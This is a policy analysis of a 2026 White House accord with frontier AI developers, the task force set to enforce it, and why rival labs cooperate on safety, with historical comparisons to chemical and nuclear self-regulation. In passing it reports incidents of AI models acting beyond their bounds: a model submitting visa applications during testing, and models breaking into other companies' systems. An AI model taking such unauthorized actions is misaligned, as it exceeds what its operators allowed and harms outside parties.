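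The accord is less open than the 2023 commitments, which asked for public reports. Companies kept that promise unevenly, but outsiders could at least see when a report was late. Under the accord, an auditor who finds serious faults can report them to the board and tell no one else. The accord also omits the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks a company cannot contain. It requires companies to remedy problems but does not require them to do so before releasing the model.

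### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

Unlike Biden's White House, Trump's set up a body to monitor whether companies kept their promises, though it took a few weeks to settle on its form. On the day of the accord, Trump was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. On 4 October he announced a government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Clayton is the chair, and Ferguson is one of three vice chairs, along with Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Defense Department.

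The task force acted before it had formally met. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group's first "action" was a response to visa applications that, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model had submitted during testing. The task force's leaders warned all companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The tone differed sharply from Vance's remarks in Paris about hand-wringing, but the warning did not mention any penalty that the task force could impose itself.

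At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the group adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual uses, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

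*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the leaders divided the work. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the accord. Participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Bloomberg cited.

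The working group's subject came up again on 3 December, when the task force's leaders met the six signatories and agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reproduces the list that the White House published that evening. By 31 December 2026 each company will:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
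- announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

Semafor's first report, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), said that the meeting added heft to the agreement. It did, because people can see when a company misses a deadline. The meeting came only nine weeks after the signing, whereas nobody set dates for the 2023 commitments during the rest of Biden's term.

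But most of the deadlines are for starting work. A company must hire its auditor by December 31, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. Each company writes its own minimum standards. The companies will probably choose their first auditors before the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning can accredit any.

### The case for working with companies

In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that Vance presented the accord as proof that the government could do better by working with AI companies than by regulating them. Trump compared the text to a constitution. Sacks compared the lunch to Bretton Woods, the 1944 conference at which 44 countries designed the post-war monetary system.

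Sacks's comparison is far too grand for a page of promises, but there is a sensible case for a voluntary agreement. Zuckerberg's idea became a signed text in about a week, whereas Congress had passed no law on frontier models in the three years since developers first asked for one. A voluntary text is also easy to revise, which was useful because the incidents that prompted it were only months old and nobody yet knew which controls worked. Because the companies helped write it, their engineers may also take it more seriously than a rule their lawyers had fought.

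The signatories were more restrained than the president. Amodei called the accord "a start". Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework".

### Whether the auditors would be independent

Musk's joke doesn't describe the accord exactly, since each company would choose and pay an outside auditor, but it does point to a real weakness. An auditor that hopes to keep its client has a reason to be lenient. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and some of them depend on developers for access to models.

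Supporters can reply that companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts, and that investors still find those audits useful. The board committee helps, since the AI auditor reports to directors as well as to managers. But financial auditors work to public standards, under a regulator, and can be sued for careless work. Auditors of AI models had none of these reasons to be strict in December 2026. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Cofone, 2026) had warned in June that developers, rather than regulators, were increasingly setting the standards by which others judge their systems. The minimum internal standards due in January are an example.

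A related problem is that, under the June order, the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models have reached it, and nobody outside checks the decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes bringing in government-funded research centres run by outside organisations, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have the necessary staff and secure buildings, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not rely on developers' money. The federation concedes that this would add time and cost. The proposal would do more to protect the reviews from the industry than from the government, because the centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

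### Secrecy

The federation also complains that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. These partners get the most capable models before anyone else, which gives them a commercial advantage as well as a defensive one. Without published criteria, a hospital group or bank that officials pass over cannot tell why, and officials could reward their friends. The federation wants NIST to publish requirements based on what a partner does. The government could do this without naming the partners or describing the models.

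The choice of the NSA also raises the question of whether the agency could use the models for its own hacking, which the order does not settle. The NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones, and it would be among the first to handle models that are exceptionally good at breaking in. The order calls for "appropriate" limits on how the government uses a model, but if the framework defines them, only the participants can read the definition. The administration can answer that the NSA understands the danger of such models better than any civilian agency. That is probably true, but it may not reassure customers abroad.

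The accord's December list requires companies to announce a roadmap but not to publish an auditor's findings. Companies have good reasons to withhold some details, such as a flaw they have not yet repaired. But even a short public statement on whether the auditor found the controls adequate would give rivals and customers something to rely on.

### Enforcement

The French lawyer Eric Barbry asked AFP, "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" He considered the audit the strongest measure in the accord but doubted that it would prevent another incident, because an audit examines a company's controls and cannot stop a model in the middle of a test. A week before the accord, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, had called for mandatory testing and independent review of the most advanced models. The United States, Britain, France, China and Russia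 did not join them.

Barbry also answered his own question, saying that voluntary codes "cannot simply be brushed aside", especially when calls for regulation are growing louder. A company that missed the December deadline would embarrass a president who had put his name to the promise and who controls contracts, permits and export licences. He could use those powers to penalise the company. That is a real sanction, but an unpredictable one, because it depends on whether he chooses to act.

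Existing law may help enforce the accord in limited ways. If a large developer writes the accord's controls into the safety framework that California requires it to publish, the state's attorney general can sue the developer for ignoring them. The FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, and its chairman helps lead the task force, so a false public claim to have hired an auditor would be risky. Neither the attorney general nor the FTC could use these powers against a company that sets itself low standards and meets them.

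The longer-term objection is that voluntary promises tend to stay voluntary. Before the accord, the Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) said soft law "was never meant to be a permanent solution" and warned of a decade of commitments with no enforceable accountability. On this point, the accord's last paragraph could matter more than its four layers. Members of Congress who want to require auditors and board committees can now start from a text that six companies and the president have signed, although Trump would still have to sign the bill.

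## Whether voluntary cooperation depended on government convening

Frontier developers made common promises about severe risks at the request of the White House in 2023, Britain and South Korea in 2024, and the White House again in September 2026. Between January 2025 and May 2026, when federal convening on safety was weakest, the only common text on severe risks they signed was the European Code, which details the requirements of a law. They seem to have needed a government to bring them together for such promises, but in the same months six of them agreed to warn one another of threats, and two tested each other's models, without any government asking.

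### Four explanations and what each predicts

Rival developers may cooperate on safety because a convener brings them together, they fear regulation, each benefits from it, or other governments require it. A company can have more than one of these reasons, but they lead to different expectations for the sixteen months.

If developers needed the government to bring them together, they should have signed no new commitments once the White House stopped inviting them. Companies that had stayed out, such as xAI, should have continued to do so, and companies should have become less likely to keep older promises because nobody was asking about them. Agreements between two companies should have been affected least, because they don't need a third party to arrange them.

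If companies instead cooperated to avoid regulation, cooperation should have dropped immediately in January 2025, when a federal safety law became much less likely. It should have risen again later that year, when California and New York were finalizing laws that companies would have liked to soften or replace. Companies should also have preferred cooperation that legislators could see.

If developers cooperate mainly because it benefits their own companies, a change of president should have made little difference. They should have kept exchanging warnings and accepting help from government specialists, since both improve their products. Promises that reduced their sales should have weakened as competition grew, whoever was in office.

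If other governments' rules explain the cooperation, developers' practices should have matched what those rules required and when. Safety frameworks and reports, which Europe and California require, should have continued, while practices that no law covers, such as testing a rival's model, should have started and stopped.

### The joining condition

A simple condition puts these explanations on one scale. A company joins a common arrangement if

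b + s + pR ≥ c

The letters stand for the following:

- b is the private benefit, such as learning of a jailbreak before attackers use it;
- s is the political credit for joining, which turns negative if the government frowns on those who join;
- p is the chance of a rule that joining would avert, and R is what the rule would cost the company;
- c is the cost of joining, including business lost to competitors that stay out.

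The numbers in the next table are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of these quantities. They describe a company considering a costly safety pledge and a cheaper arrangement for sharing information about threats. When the government withdraws its favour, s falls from 3 to −1. Regulation also becomes less likely, so p falls from 0.3 to 0.05. R stays at 20.

| Decision | b | s | pR | Total | c | Does the company join? |
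|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly pledge, before | 4 | 3 | 6 | 13 | 10 | Yes |
| Costly pledge, after | 4 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 10 | No |
| Threat sharing, before | 6 | 3 | 6 | 15 | 3 | Yes |
| Threat sharing, after | 6 | −1 | 1 | 6 | 3 | Yes |

After the change, the two political terms cancel out, so the company acts as it would with no government and joins only where b is at least as large as c. It therefore joins threat sharing but not the pledge.

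Either change alone would have been enough to make the company drop out of the pledge. Its total is 9 without the political credit and 8 without the threat of regulation, both short of 10. An observer who saw the company drop out could not tell which loss was responsible, because both happened at once. Anyone studying American developers after January 2025 has the same difficulty, since the convener withdrew and federal rules became unlikely at the same time.

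A foreign law can lower c, the company's cost of joining the pledge. Suppose European rules already require the company to do most of the pledged work, so that joining costs it only 3 more. Its total benefit of 4 exceeds that cost, so it joins even though the US government offers it nothing.

Leaving is also a different decision from joining, because a company that has hired its testers and written its framework has already incurred most of c, saves little by stopping, and may look bad if it does. It can therefore keep a promise that it would not make today. A promise from 2023 or 2024 that survives is thus weaker evidence than a new promise would be that companies can cooperate without a government convening them.

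The example keeps the cost of the pledge at 10 before and after the change, which probably understates a convener's effect. Part of that cost is the business a company loses to rivals that have not joined, and this loss shrinks when a president makes the same request to all the companies on the same day.

The temptation to free-ride also depends on the size of the industry. In an industry of a thousand firms, one firm's good behaviour is very unlikely to change a legislator's mind, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, counts this free riding among the main obstacles to self-regulation, because the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. With six leading companies the temptation is smaller, because one refusal can discredit the whole arrangement.

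Executives do not work through these numbers when deciding whether to sign, and some sign because they believe in the cause or because everyone else has signed. The condition is mainly useful for separating cooperation that a government has to support from cooperation that companies would choose anyway. However, it covers only the decision to join, and research on older industries suggests that companies can join without behaving better.

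### The chemical industry

The best-known study of self-regulation without penalties is about American chemical companies. In the 1980s a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and over that decade the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. A decade later the association had not expelled any member for falling short. A frontier AI developer that writes its own safety framework and chooses its own thresholds is in much the same position.

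King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* compared the programme's members with companies that stayed out. It used the emissions figures that about 1,500 firms reported to the federal environmental agency for 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. It weighted each chemical by toxicity, so one with an emergency threshold of one pound for accidental releases counted 5,000 times as much as one with a threshold of 5,000 pounds. It then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

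Large, well-known companies were more likely to be members, and so were companies that polluted more than others in their sector. Members cut their pollution no faster than non-members, and in the simpler calculations they cut it more slowly. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, a method that can detect an effect only in the few firms that joined or left after 1990. It is safer to conclude that the programme did not speed up its members' cuts than that it slowed them.

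Emissions across the whole industry fell by almost half during the period, and companies that had not joined the programme improved faster after 1990. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to them. The study measured only toxic emissions, so it could have missed progress on accidents or transport.

Companies apparently still benefited financially from membership in Responsible Care. According to Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, King and other researchers found that share prices of companies in related businesses fell after each chemical accident, no matter who was at fault. These losses became much smaller after Responsible Care began. Companies could therefore gain from a common programme without cleaning up any faster than their competitors. The same could be true of a joint AI pledge, so the number of signatures is poor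 evidence of how safe the signatories' models are.

### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear power companies did much better. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes a transformation of the industry's safety and a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the operators' discovery that an accident at any one plant could ruin them all.

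*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains how the institute works. Its staff inspect plants, grade them and recommend improvements. They rely mostly on peer pressure, but an operator that ignores them can also face consequences from its insurer and regulator. The industry's mutual insurer accepts only INPO members and uses the inspections when it sets premiums, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, can revoke a plant's licence. In one case, the institute brought about the dismissal of two top executives at a plant's owner by leaking damaging information to the Commission.

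Wolak and Taylor, who compared how the nuclear and financial industries manage risk, also credit the institute's thorough monitoring and strong incentives. King and Lenox say the institute had three advantages over Responsible Care: it dealt with fewer companies, regulation had left those companies with less to compete over, and the Commission stood behind it as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Frontier AI also has few companies, but it lacks the other two advantages. Trout sees the Frontier Model Forum as an early form of a similar body but thinks it has a very long way to go. Trout works for an AI insurance company and recommends compulsory insurance, so the article's emphasis on insurers deserves some caution, but the comparison with the Forum does not depend on that emphasis.

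A trade association has particular trouble enforcing its own rules. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* lists two main conditions for success, first a direct penalty for members that break the agreement and then clear and impartial evaluation. It adds that an association may break antitrust law by punishing its members. Effective programmes therefore rely on outside pressure, either from campaigners or from the threat of government regulation.

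The chemical and nuclear companies organized themselves without a president convening them. Nash surveyed the environmental codes of American trade associations and found them only in industries that citizens and government considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. A shared bad reputation can evidently lead companies to cooperate without a convener, but this seems to require an actual disaster. Trout notes that a 1975 law had already made nuclear operators share the cost of one another's major accidents, but they built no effective common body until the accident at Three Mile Island. AI developers had suffered no comparable disaster in 2025, which may be one reason they wrote no stricter common text on their own that year.

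### The shadow of regulation

Many political scientists believe that industries regulate themselves only when they expect binding rules, a condition known as the "shadow of hierarchy". Heritier, in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied voluntary environmental agreements in two European industries and found that the threat of legislation had prompted companies to make them. The threat weakened once the agreements had prevented the legislation, and how well each industry then performed depended on its market incentives.

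An election, rather than the developers' own good conduct, removed the threat of regulation for American AI developers, but the result was similar. Companies under the same president differed as widely as Anthropic and xAI.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked what makes companies keep such promises. They followed American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Plants were more likely to keep their promises if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the promises without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were the least likely to keep them.

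Short and Toffel's results are compatible with Heritier's finding if threats draw promises from reluctant companies, which then do as little as they can, while inspections make all companies keep their promises. The 2025 reversal removed the federal threat and ended Executive Order 14110's reporting requirement, which had been one way to monitor companies. On this reasoning, fewer companies should have made promises afterwards, and those that did should have been more sincere, but all of them should have found it easier to fall short of their promises. However, the plants Short and Toffel studied were all bound by a statute, so the results may not apply to an industry with hardly any federal safety law.

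A threat of legislation can even destroy cooperation. *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer, 2012) draws on 18 interviews to explain why an attempt to create a standard European freight container failed. A committee of transport companies reached a preliminary agreement on the container's dimensions in 1997. In 2003 the European Commission tried to help by hinting that it would legislate if the industry did not adopt a single standard. The companies believed the threat, and the process immediately began to fail. Meyer argues that the threat drew the committee's work into a political fight.

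Companies that disliked the design could presumably ignore it while it was voluntary, but had to oppose it once it might bind them. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could meet the same opposition, since some in the industry already fear that three companies will write rules for everyone. But Meyer describes a single case, in which the companies all needed the same technical design. AI developers can cooperate on safety without building their models the same way, so they have less to disagree about.

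### The predictions and the outcomes

The next table sets the four explanations against each form of cooperation. The last column gives the outcome between January 2025 and May 2026.

| Form of cooperation | If a convener is needed | If companies fear regulation | If it pays privately | If other governments require it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New joint promises on severe risks | Stop | Stop, then return as states legislate | Rare, because they are costly | Appear where a foreign government offers a text | Only the European Code |
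| Published safety frameworks | Decay | Decay, then recover | Survive if customers value them | Survive and follow the legal text | Survived and became fuller |
| Promises to hold back a risky model | Weaken | Weaken | Weaken | Survive only under the Code | Weakened in companies' own policies |
| Government testing | Shrinks | Shrinks | Continues | Little effect on American testing | Continued, and three companies joined in May 2026 |
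| Sharing information about threats | Slows | Slows | Continues | Little effect | Agreement signed in March 2025 and then used |
| Testing each other's models | Unlikely | Unlikely | Happens when useful | Little effect | Happened once |
| Common public positions | Fade | Fade | Companies diverge | Companies seek one national rule | Companies diverged, though most wanted one national rule |

New joint promises are the best evidence that a convener mattered. Developers drew up no common standard of their own in the second half of 2025, even though they feared regulation and could have offered a credible standard to California and New York as an alternative. OpenAI did ask California to accept the European Code. When a government convened them, developers tended to sign whatever it wanted. In New Delhi in February 2026, India asked for usage data and tests in more languages, and developers agreed.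 When the White House asked for controls on frontier models in September 2026, even Meta and xAI signed.

Zuckerberg reportedly drafted that last text, so developers do not depend on officials for ideas. But they do seem to need an occasion where each can see that the others are signing too. A government can arrange one more easily than a competitor can, partly because a company that invites its rivals to discuss restraint has to worry about antitrust law.

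Threat sharing fits the private-benefit explanation much better, because the Forum's members gain from the warnings without giving up sales. Government testing also fits it, but less closely, because a government agency did the testing and some of the companies that signed in May 2026 may have wanted to please the government as a customer.

Private benefit is a weaker explanation for the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models. The tests stopped after a single published round, although companies would be expected to continue work they found useful. The benefit may have been too small to outweigh the growing hostility between the two companies, in which case a government convener might have kept the testing going.

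The Seoul deadline probably helped produce the safety frameworks, and foreign and state rules later helped keep them in place and expand them. Companies also had little to gain from withdrawing documents they had already written.

All four explanations allow for the weakening of promises to pause, so it does little to show which is right. Companies' public positions also help little, since almost any theory predicts that rivals' positions will diverge when nothing keeps them aligned.

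Overall, developers depended on government convening for joint public promises that restrict what they can sell, but much less for testing and exchanging warnings. The worked example has roughly the same division, but it was built to show how such a division could arise, so it is not further evidence that it did.

### Rival causes

Competition from China also grew around the time of the 2025 reversal. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. A strong Chinese competitor outside any American agreement raises c for every developer, because each gives up more by showing restraint. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, most of them while Biden was president.

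The companies used the race as an argument. OpenAI warned the White House in March 2025 of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote of a "global AI competition" that policy would decide. Abiri traces this argument against regulation to 2022 and thinks it persists because it serves companies and politicians. So the argument is older than the reversal, although the new administration was far more receptive to it.

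Fear of China may well explain why companies weakened their promises to pause, but it explains the lack of new joint promises less well. Most of the American developers accepted the European Code in the summer of 2025, when they were already competing with China, and a pledge to test models or report on them would have burdened them far less than a pause. The competition also gave rival developers a reason to cooperate, as they did against copying by Chinese companies. Competition with China is also not fully separate from federal policy, since the administration gave it as a reason for the reversal.

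Commercial pressure is the strongest alternative explanation. When Trout wrote, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, about 75 times its last annual revenue, and xAI at about 800 times its revenue. Trout argues that companies with such valuations must keep growing or lose their backers. They will work hard on faults that customers notice, such as invented facts, and neglect rare disasters, because preventing a disaster that probably would not have happened in a given year wins no business.

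Commercial pressure would produce much the same pattern as the loss of a convener, with developers continuing useful repairs but giving up costly restraint. It also began before that loss. Trout's examples of neglect include a Washington Post article from July 2024, when Biden was president, in which OpenAI employees said the company had failed the first test of its promise to make its AI safe. The low pledge scores from the end of 2024 fit this explanation too. Commercial pressure less easily explains why joint promises returned in September 2026, when competition was at least as fierce as before.

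Rising capabilities worked in the opposite direction. More dangerous models make warnings and outside testing more valuable, which raises b, and they frighten legislators, which raises p. If the benefit of the costly pledge in the example rises from 4 to 10, the company joins again, even with no more political support than before. Greater danger could therefore have hidden some of the reversal's damage. Government testing grew in May 2026, but it might have grown sooner or further under a government that was still asking for it, so the growth does not show that the reversal was harmless.

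The Forum's information-sharing agreement, the safety frameworks and the first testing agreements all resulted from decisions that companies made before 2025, while Biden was president.

It is fairest to consider only cooperation that began after the inauguration. Developers then started testing each other's models, their researchers wrote jointly about models' written reasoning, and three developers began exchanging information about copying. None of these projects required a company to delay a product or give up a sale. The Code's rule on holding back risky models can require that, but a public authority had asked for the rule.

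### Why only a limited causal conclusion is possible

King and Lenox compared about 1,500 companies inside and outside a programme, before and after it began, yet their most striking result did not survive a stricter test. A study of the 2025 reversal would have only five leading American developers to examine, and the policy changed for all of them on the same day. No similar group kept a federal convener, so there is no comparison to show what would have happened without the reversal.

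Foreign developers are a poor comparison for US developers. Mistral's government was still hosting summits, but France had shifted its attention away from severe risks before Trump took office. Mistral also never published the framework it had promised at Seoul. Chinese developers work under a different political system and had made fewer promises.

With so few companies, one owner's choices can also look like an industry trend. Musk owns xAI, the developer with the weakest safety record, and had direct access to the president for part of this period. If xAI had had a more cautious owner, the gap between the best and worst developers would have been much smaller under the same federal policy.

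Companies probably also influenced federal policy. OpenAI had begun to resist binding rules in 2024, and developers' requests helped shape the Action Plan. If companies wanted less federal pressure and then got it, their later conduct may reflect their existing preferences as much as the government's actions.

The White House's return to convening developers in 2026 provides a little evidence, because two periods with a White House host can now be compared with one without. Developers made joint promises on severe risks in both periods with a host, but in the period without one they did so only where Europe supplied the text. However, the comparison covers only three periods, and when the White House resumed convening, models had just broken into other companies' systems and an election was approaching. Either the break-ins or the election could have led developers to cooperate.

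Much of the relevant conduct is also secret, so outsiders would not know if threat sharing or government testing had fallen by a third in 2025. Records of why each company signed or declined a particular request would be better evidence than any further count of signatures. A few such records may become public through the antitrust lawsuit that accuses four developers of cooperating illegally.
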